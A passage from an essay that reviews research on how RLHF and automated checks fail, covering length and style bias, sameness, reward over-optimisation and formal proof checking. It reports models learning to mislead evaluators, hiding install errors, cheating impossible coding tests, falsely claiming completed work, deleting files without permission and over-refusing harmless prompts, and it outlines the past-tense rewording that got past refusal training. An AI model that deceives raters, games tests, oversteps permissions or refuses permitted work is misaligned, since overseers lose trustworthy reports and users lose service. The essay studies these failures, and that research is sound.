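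The model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first. In one problem, a cinema clerk gives change to a queue of customers. Evaluators quickly rejected a program with a line that looked up customers before the start of the queue. The later program was also wrong, but it had no such line and passed all five of the evaluator's tests.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing on the programs in this experiment. A similar detector had identified flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

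### Faults in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first re-ran the reading task with the original code and the Chatbot Arena reward model. As in the original, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the pre-RLHF model that Wen and colleagues had published chose B for 88.5% of questions. Someone judging one answer at a time would not notice this pattern, though it is obvious from a count of the answers.

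The researchers then examined the code and found that it cut each passage to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. It was a reasonable judge of this because it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full passages.

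The second fault was that the reward model was not given the passage, only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument. It could not check whether an answer was right or a quotation was real, so it could only score how plausible the argument sounded. A model that had not been given the relevant part of the story could only guess, and could then increase its reward by defending the guess more persuasively.

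Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2, which has a 4,096-token limit, with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. In the original set-up, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%. A training curve in their appendix starts lower, at 36%, and ends at 70%. Early in training, some responses reached the length limit before giving an answer, which may explain why the curve starts so far below chance.

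In another run, the researchers kept the new model and the reasoning step but brought back both faults. Accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain had come from the passages. However, reward hacking did not return, by their definition of rising reward with falling accuracy. This conflicts with their summary, where they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the two faults. The new model or the reasoning step must have made some difference.

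That run may also be closer to the original finding than their definition suggests. The reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance, much as approval rose in the original experiment while correctness barely changed. The researchers did not show people the outputs from this run, so we do not know whether the outputs had become more convincing.

The repair covered only one of the three set-ups, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Each run took eight powerful graphics processors about three days, which partly explains why they ran so few. They expect the other reading set-up to have the same problem, since its reward model didn't see the passages either. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suggest that this limit encouraged dense programs, which would be hard to read for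 reasons unrelated to evaluators, but they did not retrain the programming model to test this.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information by design, because people who evaluate models also work with limited information. The first author added that human judges in an earlier study of AI debate had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, and that the original paper never mentions the choice to limit information. One of the paper's tables omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the inputs of the trained model, which did receive a shortened passage. Readers therefore could not have worked out what the reward model received.

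The reply is right that raters often judge answers without reading all the relevant material. But a rater with three minutes and the passage can at least look up a quotation. The judge used in training could not, because it didn't have the passage. It was therefore worse informed than the people in the study, and than most developers would want their raters to be.

### What survives

The faults affect the explanation of how the reading model learned its tactics, but they do not invalidate the measurements of what people believed. The evaluators had the full passages and still accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. Arguments optimised for a judge without the passage also convinced people who had the passage but little time to read it. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,750 words, at the usual three-quarters of a word per token. To finish it in three minutes, an evaluator would have to read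 about 1,250 words a minute, several times faster than most people can.

The claim that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people is now much weaker, at least for the reading task. Developers normally try to give the model and its judge the material they need. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. They doubt the experiment shows how often it happens when developers use hired raters.

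The programming result has held up better because the reward was simple by design and the experiment did not involve the missing passages. But it is less like ordinary RLHF, because the researchers copied evaluators' habits into an automatic check instead of training on evaluators' verdicts. It shows what a model can learn from a check that is too shallow, a problem developers also have when they train on weak tests.

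The repaired reading experiment fits evaluator advantage well. With the same new model, accuracy stayed near chance without the passages and reached about 70% with them. But Chandna and colleagues restored the passages to both the model and its judge, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from better judgement. A model that can read the passage might become more accurate even if its judge rewards only plausible arguments, since true answers are often easier to defend. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train a model that sees the full passage, using a reward model that does not.

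The evaluators were more capable than the models overall, but they could not check the outputs in the time they had. The Llama 2 model did about as well as chance on reading questions that people with enough time could answer, and the programming model solved only about a third of its problems. Evaluators still accepted up to 70% of the wrong reading answers and almost half of the wrong programs. Defining evaluator advantage as greater capability therefore gives the wrong prediction here. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so the experiment does not show how much a longer time limit would have helped.

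### Raters who see only part of what happened

Missing information is easier to study mathematically than missing time or skill. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what a model learns from RLHF when the rater sees only part of what it did. They assume the rater knows that some events are hidden, forms a belief about what probably happened, and judges the model's behaviour by its average value under that belief. Training then favours the behaviour with the highest apparent value, which may not have the highest true value.

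In Lang and colleagues' main example, a model installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The rater sees only a log. Installing just the driver is worth 1 point, installing both is worth 11, and installing the driver but failing to install CUDA is worth −4. The model can add a short command that hides error messages. Lang and colleagues don't specify the extra penalty for hiding a failure. If it is 3 points, a hidden failure is worth −7.

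After a hidden failure, the log looks the same as if the model had installed the driver and stopped. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 25% chance that such a log conceals a failure. The log is then worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−7) = −1 to the rater. A visible failure is worth −4, so the rater judges the model more favorably when it hides the failure. The table gives the average values if CUDA installs successfully 80% of the time.

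| What the model does | True value | Apparent value, 25% suspicion | Apparent value, 75% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the driver and stops | 1.0 | −1.0 | −5.0 |
| Tries to install CUDA, shows errors | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Tries to install CUDA, hides errors | 7.4 | 8.6 | 7.8 |

When the rater's suspicion is 25%, RLHF trains the model to hide errors, even though the rater would prefer to see them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The model's behaviour looks more valuable because the rater overestimates it more, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. If hiding errors carries an extra penalty of c, it has the higher apparent value whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + c), which is 62.5% here.

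More suspicion is not always better. If CUDA installs successfully only 30% of the time, the best choice is to install the driver and stop. That is worth 1 point, while a visible attempt to install CUDA is worth 0.5 on average. But a rater with 75% suspicion gives the short log an apparent value of −5, so the model learns to attempt the installation to show that it is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that a model gives up true value so that the rater underestimates its work less. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing past work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

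Their main theorem holds that at least one of these two failures must occur whenever the behaviour that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best behaviour does not look best. It assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The proof rests on a simple identity:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

RLHF selects behaviour that looks better to the rater than the truly best behaviour but is worse. The rater must therefore overestimate the selected behaviour more than the best behaviour, underestimate it less, or both.

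In a blog post about the paper, Leon Lang applies the identity to answers that are simply right or wrong. Approval then equals correctness plus the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives (right answers that the evaluator rejects). If training increases approval but not correctness, false positives must become more common, false negatives less common, or both. In the programming experiment, false positives account for almost all of the change. Lang expects that tests with more models and tasks would also find fewer false negatives.

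The theory covers raters who could judge well if they saw everything. It therefore applies directly to the reward model that never saw the passages, but only by analogy to evaluators who had the passages but too little time. Lang leaves the connection to limited time and expertise for later work. The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater who weighs possibilities consistently, but real raters are not that consistent.

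One possible remedy is to account for the rater's limited view during training. If developers knew what raters believe when they see a given log, they could infer what raters value from their choices. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong behaviour. The corrected method chose the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the model still hid errors. A successful installation of CUDA looks the same whether or not the model would have hidden an error, so developers cannot infer from the rater's choices how much the rater values each case separately. Outside simple examples, developers would also have to find out what raters believe, which may differ from person to person.

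Lang also asks whether the problem affects only weak models that cannot improve honestly. The repaired reading experiment gives some support for this, since a model that could find the right answers became more accurate. The installation example suggests that the answer also depends on how hard the task is for the model. If CUDA installs successfully with probability p and suspicion is 25%, hiding errors raises the model's apparent value by 3 × (1 − p). This is 0.6 points when p is 80% and 0.03 points when p is 99%. With β at 0.1 in the training objective, the best solution multiplies the odds of hiding errors by about 400 in the first case and by 1.35 in the second. A more capable model has fewer failures to hide on the same task, but the incentive returns if developers give it harder tasks on which it still often fails.

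## Flaws that raters could easily have seen

Padding, heavy formatting, stock phrases and needless refusals are among the best-known habits of assistants trained with RLHF. If a user asks which bin takes glass jars and gets two headings and nine bullet points, any rater can see, without looking anything up, that the answer is too long. If RLHF failed mainly where raters can't tell good outputs from bad, flaws like this should be rare.

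These flaws have several causes, and only some of them involve a rater choosing the worse output.

### Long answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons: people's choices between WebGPT answers, votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and dialogues that a model had written in better and worse versions. RLHF made the outputs longer in all three cases.

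To see how much of the reward came from length, the researchers grouped outputs by length into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each band. They also trained models that were rewarded only for how close their outputs came to a target length, such as 156 tokens. The win rates in the table are against the starting model.

| Data | Longer output preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens, before and after | Reward gain not due to length | RLHF wins | Length-only training wins |
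|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Dialogues | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure is rough because few WebGPT outputs from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the figure was 15%.

The win rates came from AI judges, which may be biased toward long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected a similar automatic judge for length, and its rankings then matched those from people's votes on Chatbot Arena more closely (a correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94), so the judge had probably favored length more than people did. But length can't explain all the gains from length-only training. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight outputs from the starting model, the WebGPT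 answers were longer than those from length-only training but won only 48% of comparisons.

The raters were only partly to blame. They chose the longer WebGPT answer 55.7% of the time, and it may often have been the better one. The reward model turned this slight preference into a much stronger one. Its predictions were close to 50/50 on most of its training examples, and its confident predictions mostly followed length, even when they were wrong. Even if the reward model had matched the raters' preference exactly, optimisation would have amplified it. At the penalty strength used in these experiments (β = 0.04), the exact solution to the optimisation problem multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 300.

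Singhal and colleagues also tried removing examples until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On the Stack Exchange data, this produced answers averaging 148 tokens, which were shorter than the starting model's and beat standard RLHF's 57% of the time. On the WebGPT data, the reward model trained this way predicted only 52.6% of choices correctly, so it had learned little from the raters apart from length.

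### Formatting and tone

Voters on Chatbot Arena also respond to how an answer looks. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, which ran the site, added style to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the chance of one model beating another depends on the difference in their strengths plus a weighted difference in each style feature. Length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A model with a one-unit lead in normalised length would therefore win about 56% of votes against an equally strong model, compared with about 51% for the same lead in lists.

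These weights were large enough to reorder the rankings. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that the analysis was observational. If better answers also tend to be longer, the correction removes credit for some real quality as well as for padding.

Tone matters too. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later analysis from the same site, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to answers in every other tone except mildly negative.

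In April 2025 Meta took advantage of such tastes by entering an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena, where it reached second place. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the site published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emojis. The site said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. The experimental model ranked fifth when the site corrected for length and formatting, and the standard version ranked 32nd when the site tested it. The gap between the two versions is therefore much larger than length and formatting can explain. Adding emojis and tone to the correction also lowered the experimental model's rank, but the two versions may have differed in other ways too. *The Leaderboard Illusion*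 (2025) describes further problems with Arena rankings, which it traces partly to the site's concessions to large model providers.

The voters could see every emoticon, so this looks like preference bias, though a friendly opening or a neat list may improve a single answer. It becomes a flaw when it appears in every answer, and a person voting on one pair doesn't have to read the rest. Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, argues that people comparing answers just to compare them may fall for padding, while someone debugging a program will choose the model that finishes the job fastest. If he is right, developers could keep the same raters and ask them to judge a week's work with each model instead of a pair of answers.

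Raters can also favor a polished answer because they missed its errors. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. When evaluators scored accuracy separately from other qualities, AI judges became much better at assessing it, but crowd-workers did not improve significantly. If the crowd-workers had noticed the errors but cared more about polish, their accuracy scores should have reflected those errors, so they probably missed many of them.

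Style still affects votes on recent models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a newer ranking that corrects for length, formatting and loading time. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's comparison site, warns that the effect of style is hard to separate from what users really prefer. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) records that in July 2026 the site began ranking models by factual accuracy as well as by votes. The people who run these rankings evidently still expect style to sway voters, though none of this evidence measures how padded the answers of 2026 models are.

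### Sameness

If a hundred people ask an assistant for a joke about coffee, many of them may get the same one. Even a skilled and patient rater can't see this flaw by comparing two jokes, because each joke may be good on its own and the repetition shows only across the whole set of answers.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to a liking for familiar text. They model the reward for an output y as

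r(y) = true quality + α × log p₀(y) + noise

Here p₀(y) is the probability that a pretrained model gives the output, which measures how typical that output is. If α is above zero, raters favour typical text even when its quality is no higher. To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness score, and found that the more typical answer tended to get a higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B to measure typicality, and at 0.65 using GLM 4.5. This preference may also explain some stock phrases, which are typical text by definition, though the researchers didn't test particular phrases. Answers with the same correctness score can still differ in other ways, such as clarity, so part of the estimate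 may reflect quality.

Putting this reward into the exact solution of the training objective gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

Among outputs of equal quality, the last factor cancels, and training raises each starting probability to a power greater than 1. Suppose a model produces three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2 and the percentages become about 66%, 24% and 11%. If β is 0.02 instead, the power is 6 and the model produces the first joke 95% of the time. A perfect reward model would not prevent this, because it would reproduce the raters' preference for familiar text.

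The trained model can still produce the other jokes. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers instead of one, with a probability for each, and this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. By their measure, this method recovered about two-thirds of the pretrained model's diversity.

Sameness remains common in 2026. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models were asked to choose among options that should have been equally likely, they gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the odds favouring the leading option over its rival were above e¹⁴, or more than a million to one. The paper links the problem to training for instruction-following, which includes demonstrations as well as comparisons. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*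 (2026) tested models including Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6, and found that most of them favoured the option labelled C whatever it stood for. Raters' taste in prose seems unlikely to have taught them that, so sameness probably has other causes as well.

### Requests that raters never judged

Training can also go wrong on requests that were missing from the comparisons. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). They added 200 prompts that a model should refuse, to check whether it could tell the difference. With Meta's original standing instructions, Llama 2's chat version fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 22%. Without those instructions it fully refused 14%, so the training accounted for only part of the problem.

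Models sometimes make the opposite error and comply with harmful requests. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about how people used to do these things. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests. For 88% of the requests, it complied with at least one of up to 20 rewordings, as judged by GPT-4.

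A rater could easily have seen the flaws in most of these outputs. Anyone who knows what a Python process is can see that the refusal is silly, and changing the tense of a dangerous question doesn't make the answer look safe. The raters' judgement didn't help because nobody asked them to judge answers to enough prompts of this kind. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples that included past-tense requests, it learned to refuse them. Refusal generalised less usefully than instruction-following did in InstructGPT, because it spread to harmless questions with alarming words but not to harmful questions in another tense.

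These rates come from models from 2023 and 2024 and would be a poor guide to models released in 2026. A newer measure, the Alignment Index (Arena, 2026), covers 27 recent models in 90,000 sessions in which a model uses tools to carry out a task. It measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims of having completed something, so it doesn't update the figures for refusals or rewordings.

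### When the reward model is wrong

Some flawed outputs score highly with the reward model even though raters would reject them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) isolated this problem by replacing human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always choosing the one it scored higher. They used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised a language model against a proxy. Because the gold score serves as true quality, the labels contain no rater error.

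As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This is over-optimisation. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, and found that two formulas fitted the gold score R:

best of n outputs: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

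The coefficient a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide. If a is 1 and b is 0.25 (invented values), the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, where the developer keeps the best of about 150 outputs and the gold score has risen by 1 standard deviation. At d = 3, the best of about 22,000, the gain falls to 0.75, although the proxy scores these outputs higher. The researchers chose the formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it successfully predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

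The fall happens partly because optimisation leads the model to produce outputs unlike any the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length even after answers become absurd. Gao and colleagues had seen models write very long answers where people would have wanted short ones. Padding can therefore come from the raters' preference for length, from the reward model exaggerating that preference, or from both. Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train directly on comparisons, and correcting for length didn't prevent the decline.

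Larger proxies and more comparisons slowed the decline. A more capable language model didn't make it worse. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same d and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mild evidence against the forecast that RLHF weakens as models improve, but only two model sizes were tested, and Gao and colleagues thought neither model was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

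More data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence from the starting model. Allowing more divergence than about log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Ignoring constants, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by about 11%.

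Raters can help more if developers pause after each round of training and have them compare the model's latest outputs, because they then see the absurdly long answers and vote against them. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the final gold score, if the coefficients stay the same in each round. This remedy works only for flaws that raters can recognise.

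### How repairs affect the pattern

Developers repair the flaws that people notice, so the flaws left in a released model will tend to be hard to see, even if training produced easy-to-see and hard-to-see flaws equally often. The table below uses invented numbers to show three ways training might produce 200 flaws. In each case, developers then repair 90% of the flaws that are easy to see and 10% of the others.

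| What training produces | Easy to see, before repair | Hard to see, before repair | Easy to see, after repair | Hard to see, after repair | Share of remaining flaws that are hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly hard-to-see flaws | 40 | 160 | 4 | 144 | 97% |
| Equal numbers | 100 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| Mostly easy-to-see flaws | 160 | 40 | 16 | 36 | 69% |

In every row, most of the flaws left after repair are hard to see, even in the row where training did worst on outputs that raters could judge. Evaluator advantage predicts that the remaining flaws will be mostly hard to see, but someone who examined only released models would find that pattern whether or not the explanation was true.

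Published lists of flaws have the opposite bias, because people report what they notice. GPT-4o's flattery became widely known within days, while a subtly wrong answer about tax may never reach anyone who could recognise the error. Developers also don't always fix the flaws that people notice, and one who wants votes has little reason to remove the emoticons that win them. Arena found that scores on its index improved from one generation of models to the next, but that leading models still sometimes deleted files without permission and claimed to have done checks that they hadn't done. Users may never discover these false claims, though they will soon notice the deleted files.

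To separate the effect of repairs from that of raters' ability, researchers would have to count flaws before any repair. They could draw a random sample of outputs from a model straight after one round of RLHF, and another from the starting model. Experts with ample time would list the flaws in both samples, and ordinary raters working at their usual speed would then try to find those flaws. If raters' ability explains why training worked, RLHF should have removed many of the flaws that raters find and few of the others. If it removed both sorts equally, the clustering in released models would be a result of repair. The copies of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 saved at each training stage would suit this test. In a stronger test, researchers would train two copies of one model on ratings from different groups, give only one group enough time and sources to check the outputs, and compare the copies' flaws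 before any repair.

The experiments on length and over-optimisation come from single training runs without repair, and both produced flaws that anyone could see. They rule out a strict version of the clustering claim, in which RLHF fails only where raters can't judge, but they don't show which sort of flaw is more common, because the researchers were looking for particular ones.

Repair also depends on people's judgement. If much of the good behaviour of released models comes from the cycle of reading and retraining that Hubinger describes, people's ability to judge outputs still mattered, but more because developers looked for faults than because paid raters voted on pairs. The forecast would then stand even if the clustering claim were false, because developers can't repair faults they are unable to recognise.

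## Code and mathematics, where machines can check

In code and mathematics, software can do much of the checking that raters do elsewhere. It can run tests on a program and confirm each step of a proof written in a formal language. More capable models usually produce work that is harder to check, so it is difficult to tell whether a problem comes from the greater capability or from the harder checking. Code and mathematics help separate the two, because some of what very capable models produce in these fields is easy to check.

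### Capability and checkability

Early RLHF research had already produced a weak system that fooled its evaluators, the robot hand mentioned earlier that only appeared to grasp its object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, describes this hand and other simulated robots that learned from people's choices between pairs of video clips. One robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code but easy to recognise, from about 900 choices that took a person less than an hour. When the researchers spent two hours writing their own definition of a backflip, the result was less elegant.

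Both robots were far less capable than the people judging them, so capability can't explain why one learned the task and the other only appeared to do it. The clips showed a backflip clearly but gave little sense of depth. The researchers fixed the second case without cleverer evaluators or a weaker robot, by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge distance.

Even with very capable systems, some outputs are much easier to check than others. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported new results on open problems from an internal version of its Astra model. The model also rewrote each argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, many without a formal proof, and withdrew three within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing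 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

| | Easy for evaluators to check | Hard for evaluators to check |
|---|---|---|
| System much less capable than its evaluators | Simulated backflip: people recognised a good one at once | Simulated robot hand: it appeared to grasp the object |
| System that solves open research problems | Ten results with Lean proofs: a computer confirmed the steps | Manuscripts without formal proofs: experts have to read them to find the errors |

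In these four cases, evaluators' verdicts were reliable when the output was easy to check, however capable the system was. Four chosen examples can't establish a general rule, and the bottom row covers only finished outputs because OpenAI has not explained how it trained the model. The robot hand is better evidence because the problem went away when the researchers changed what evaluators could see.

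A model's capability still affects how easily people can check its work. A more capable model can write longer and less familiar arguments, which are harder to check. But it can also translate its own argument into Lean, which makes the result easier to check than a weaker model's written proof. The forecast that RLHF will weaken as models improve accounts for only the first effect.

### How a proof checker works

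In Lean, an author writes the definitions, the statement and the proof. The software accepts the proof only if each step follows, by fixed rules, from the definitions, the axioms or results it has already checked. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) discusses a small example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1.

A formal proof might begin by stating that the expression equals (x + 1)(x − 1)². The software multiplies this out and checks that it matches. The first factor can't be negative because x is at least −1, and the second can't because it is a square. The proof then applies a library result that the product of two such factors isn't negative either. If the author had written (x − 1)(x + 1)² by mistake, the software would have got x³ + x² − x − 1 and reported an error.

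According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), developers keep the program that checks proofs small so that people can audit it. A proof that passes and uses no unproved assumptions can be wrong only if the checker is wrong. So the false positive rate is close to zero for the exact statement in the file, even if the proof is too long or obscure for anyone to read.

Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Someone looking for the prime factors of 8,633 by trial and error may have to divide by 24 primes, but needs only one multiplication to check the answer 89 × 97. Similarly, a mathematician may try hundreds of approaches that fail, while the checker only has to follow the one that worked.

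Ordinary written proofs are harder to check because authors leave out steps that the reader has to supply. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about ten research-level problems, OpenAI says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on grading long proofs during training: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." OpenAI could find three former olympiad winners to grade a model's answers to six problems, but not to grade every attempt in a training run.

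*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the paper behind OpenAI's post, estimated that 5,000 comparisons in its robot experiments took about five hours of work, or less than four seconds each, and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

### What a formal proof leaves unchecked

A checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one. For example, a checker would accept a proof that "every even prime above 2 is a perfect square", which is true because there are no such primes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an audit that found hundreds of defects in collections of Lean problems used to test models. The defects included missing assumptions and statements that were true only because their conditions could never be met. A model that proves such a statement gets full credit, even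 though the problem was meant to pose a different theorem.

Models can also leave a gap in the proof. Lean has a placeholder that lets an author temporarily assume a result, and another audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs by one model on one benchmark because they relied on it. Software can find a placeholder by searching the file, but a wrong statement may look normal.

Even careful mathematicians make mistakes when they translate statements into formal language. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal by hand and reviewed the translations. Two AI models then found real mistakes in 11 of them. In seven other cases the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, and the theorem was false without it. The same work reports that FormalConjectures, a public collection of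 3,604 formal statements, had received 511 corrections by 2 October 2026. Some statements may have needed more than one correction, so the share with errors may be lower than 511 in 3,604.

The statements that a person has to read are short. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured the Lean files for OpenAI's ten results and found 379 times as much proof as material that a person has to read. But the files define many of the central notions afresh instead of using the standard library's definitions, so a reader has to know the field well enough to tell whether each new definition is right. According to OpenAI's own records, no human expert in the field had done this check.

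A formal proof can also be correct without matching the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT the wrong factorisation above and asked it to translate the argument into Lean. It returned a working proof that used the right factorisation. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the code might have concluded that the written argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's best-known result. In September 2026 the company announced a proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. This is one of the Millennium Prize Problems. One step in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the corresponding Lean code needs five and so proves something weaker. Another bound has a different form and a different proof in the code.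 Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. They object that the code doesn't confirm the paper's intermediate arguments, which other mathematicians may want to use. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity across all possible mathematical texts, though a particular paper may still be possible to translate.

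A dispute over another prize problem concerns the main claim itself. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it. The committee then released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a sharply critical blog post, argued afterwards that the code proves only a weak form of existence. The official problem description excludes this form unless the solver also proves further properties. A later post on the same blog, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, reports that the full manuscript is now public and that the committee's assessments mainly check whether the code matches the written claims.

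The blog is one critic's view, and it accuses OpenAI of fraud, which this mismatch wouldn't prove. But its main point rests on a published sentence that specialists can compare with the theorem. If the critic is right, the prize problem would still be unsolved even if every step of the proof were correct.

### Training on automatic checks

Automatic checks can also replace raters during training. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a common version in which the model writes several solutions to the same problem. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its answer matches a reference answer, or if its code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. One widely used algorithm then calculates an "advantage" for each solution:

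advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a share p of the group passes, each passing solution has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). With eight solutions, that advantage is 1 if four pass and about 2.65 if only one does. If none pass, all rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

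The model therefore learns most from rare successes, which helps with hard problems if the successes are genuine. But suppose a test contains an error, so no correct program can pass it. Seven programs are honest attempts at the task, and they fail. The eighth checks for the test's inputs and prints the expected outputs. It has an advantage of 2.65, while each of the others has −0.38, so the model learns to cheat. If all eight had failed, it would have learned nothing from the task.

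No rater judged any of these programs, but the training still depended on human judgement. Yang, Fu and colleagues point out that people still influence it through the reference answer or tests that come with each task. The person who writes them can spend a whole afternoon on one problem, and the developer can use the result for millions of outputs. A rater who reads a program might notice that it only prints memorised answers, whereas a test that can be passed this way will reward every program that does it. In the 2024 programming experiment, a model rewarded for passing two easy tests learned to write incorrect programs that people also tended to accept.

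Tests are weaker than formal proofs because they cover only some of the possible inputs. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need more than 580 years to try them all. Checking only the final answer to a mathematics problem can also miss errors, because a model can reach the right number by a bad argument.

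### Cheating on impossible tasks

Researchers can look for cheating by giving a model a task with no honest solution, because any apparent success must then be false. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two figures from the developers' system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples.

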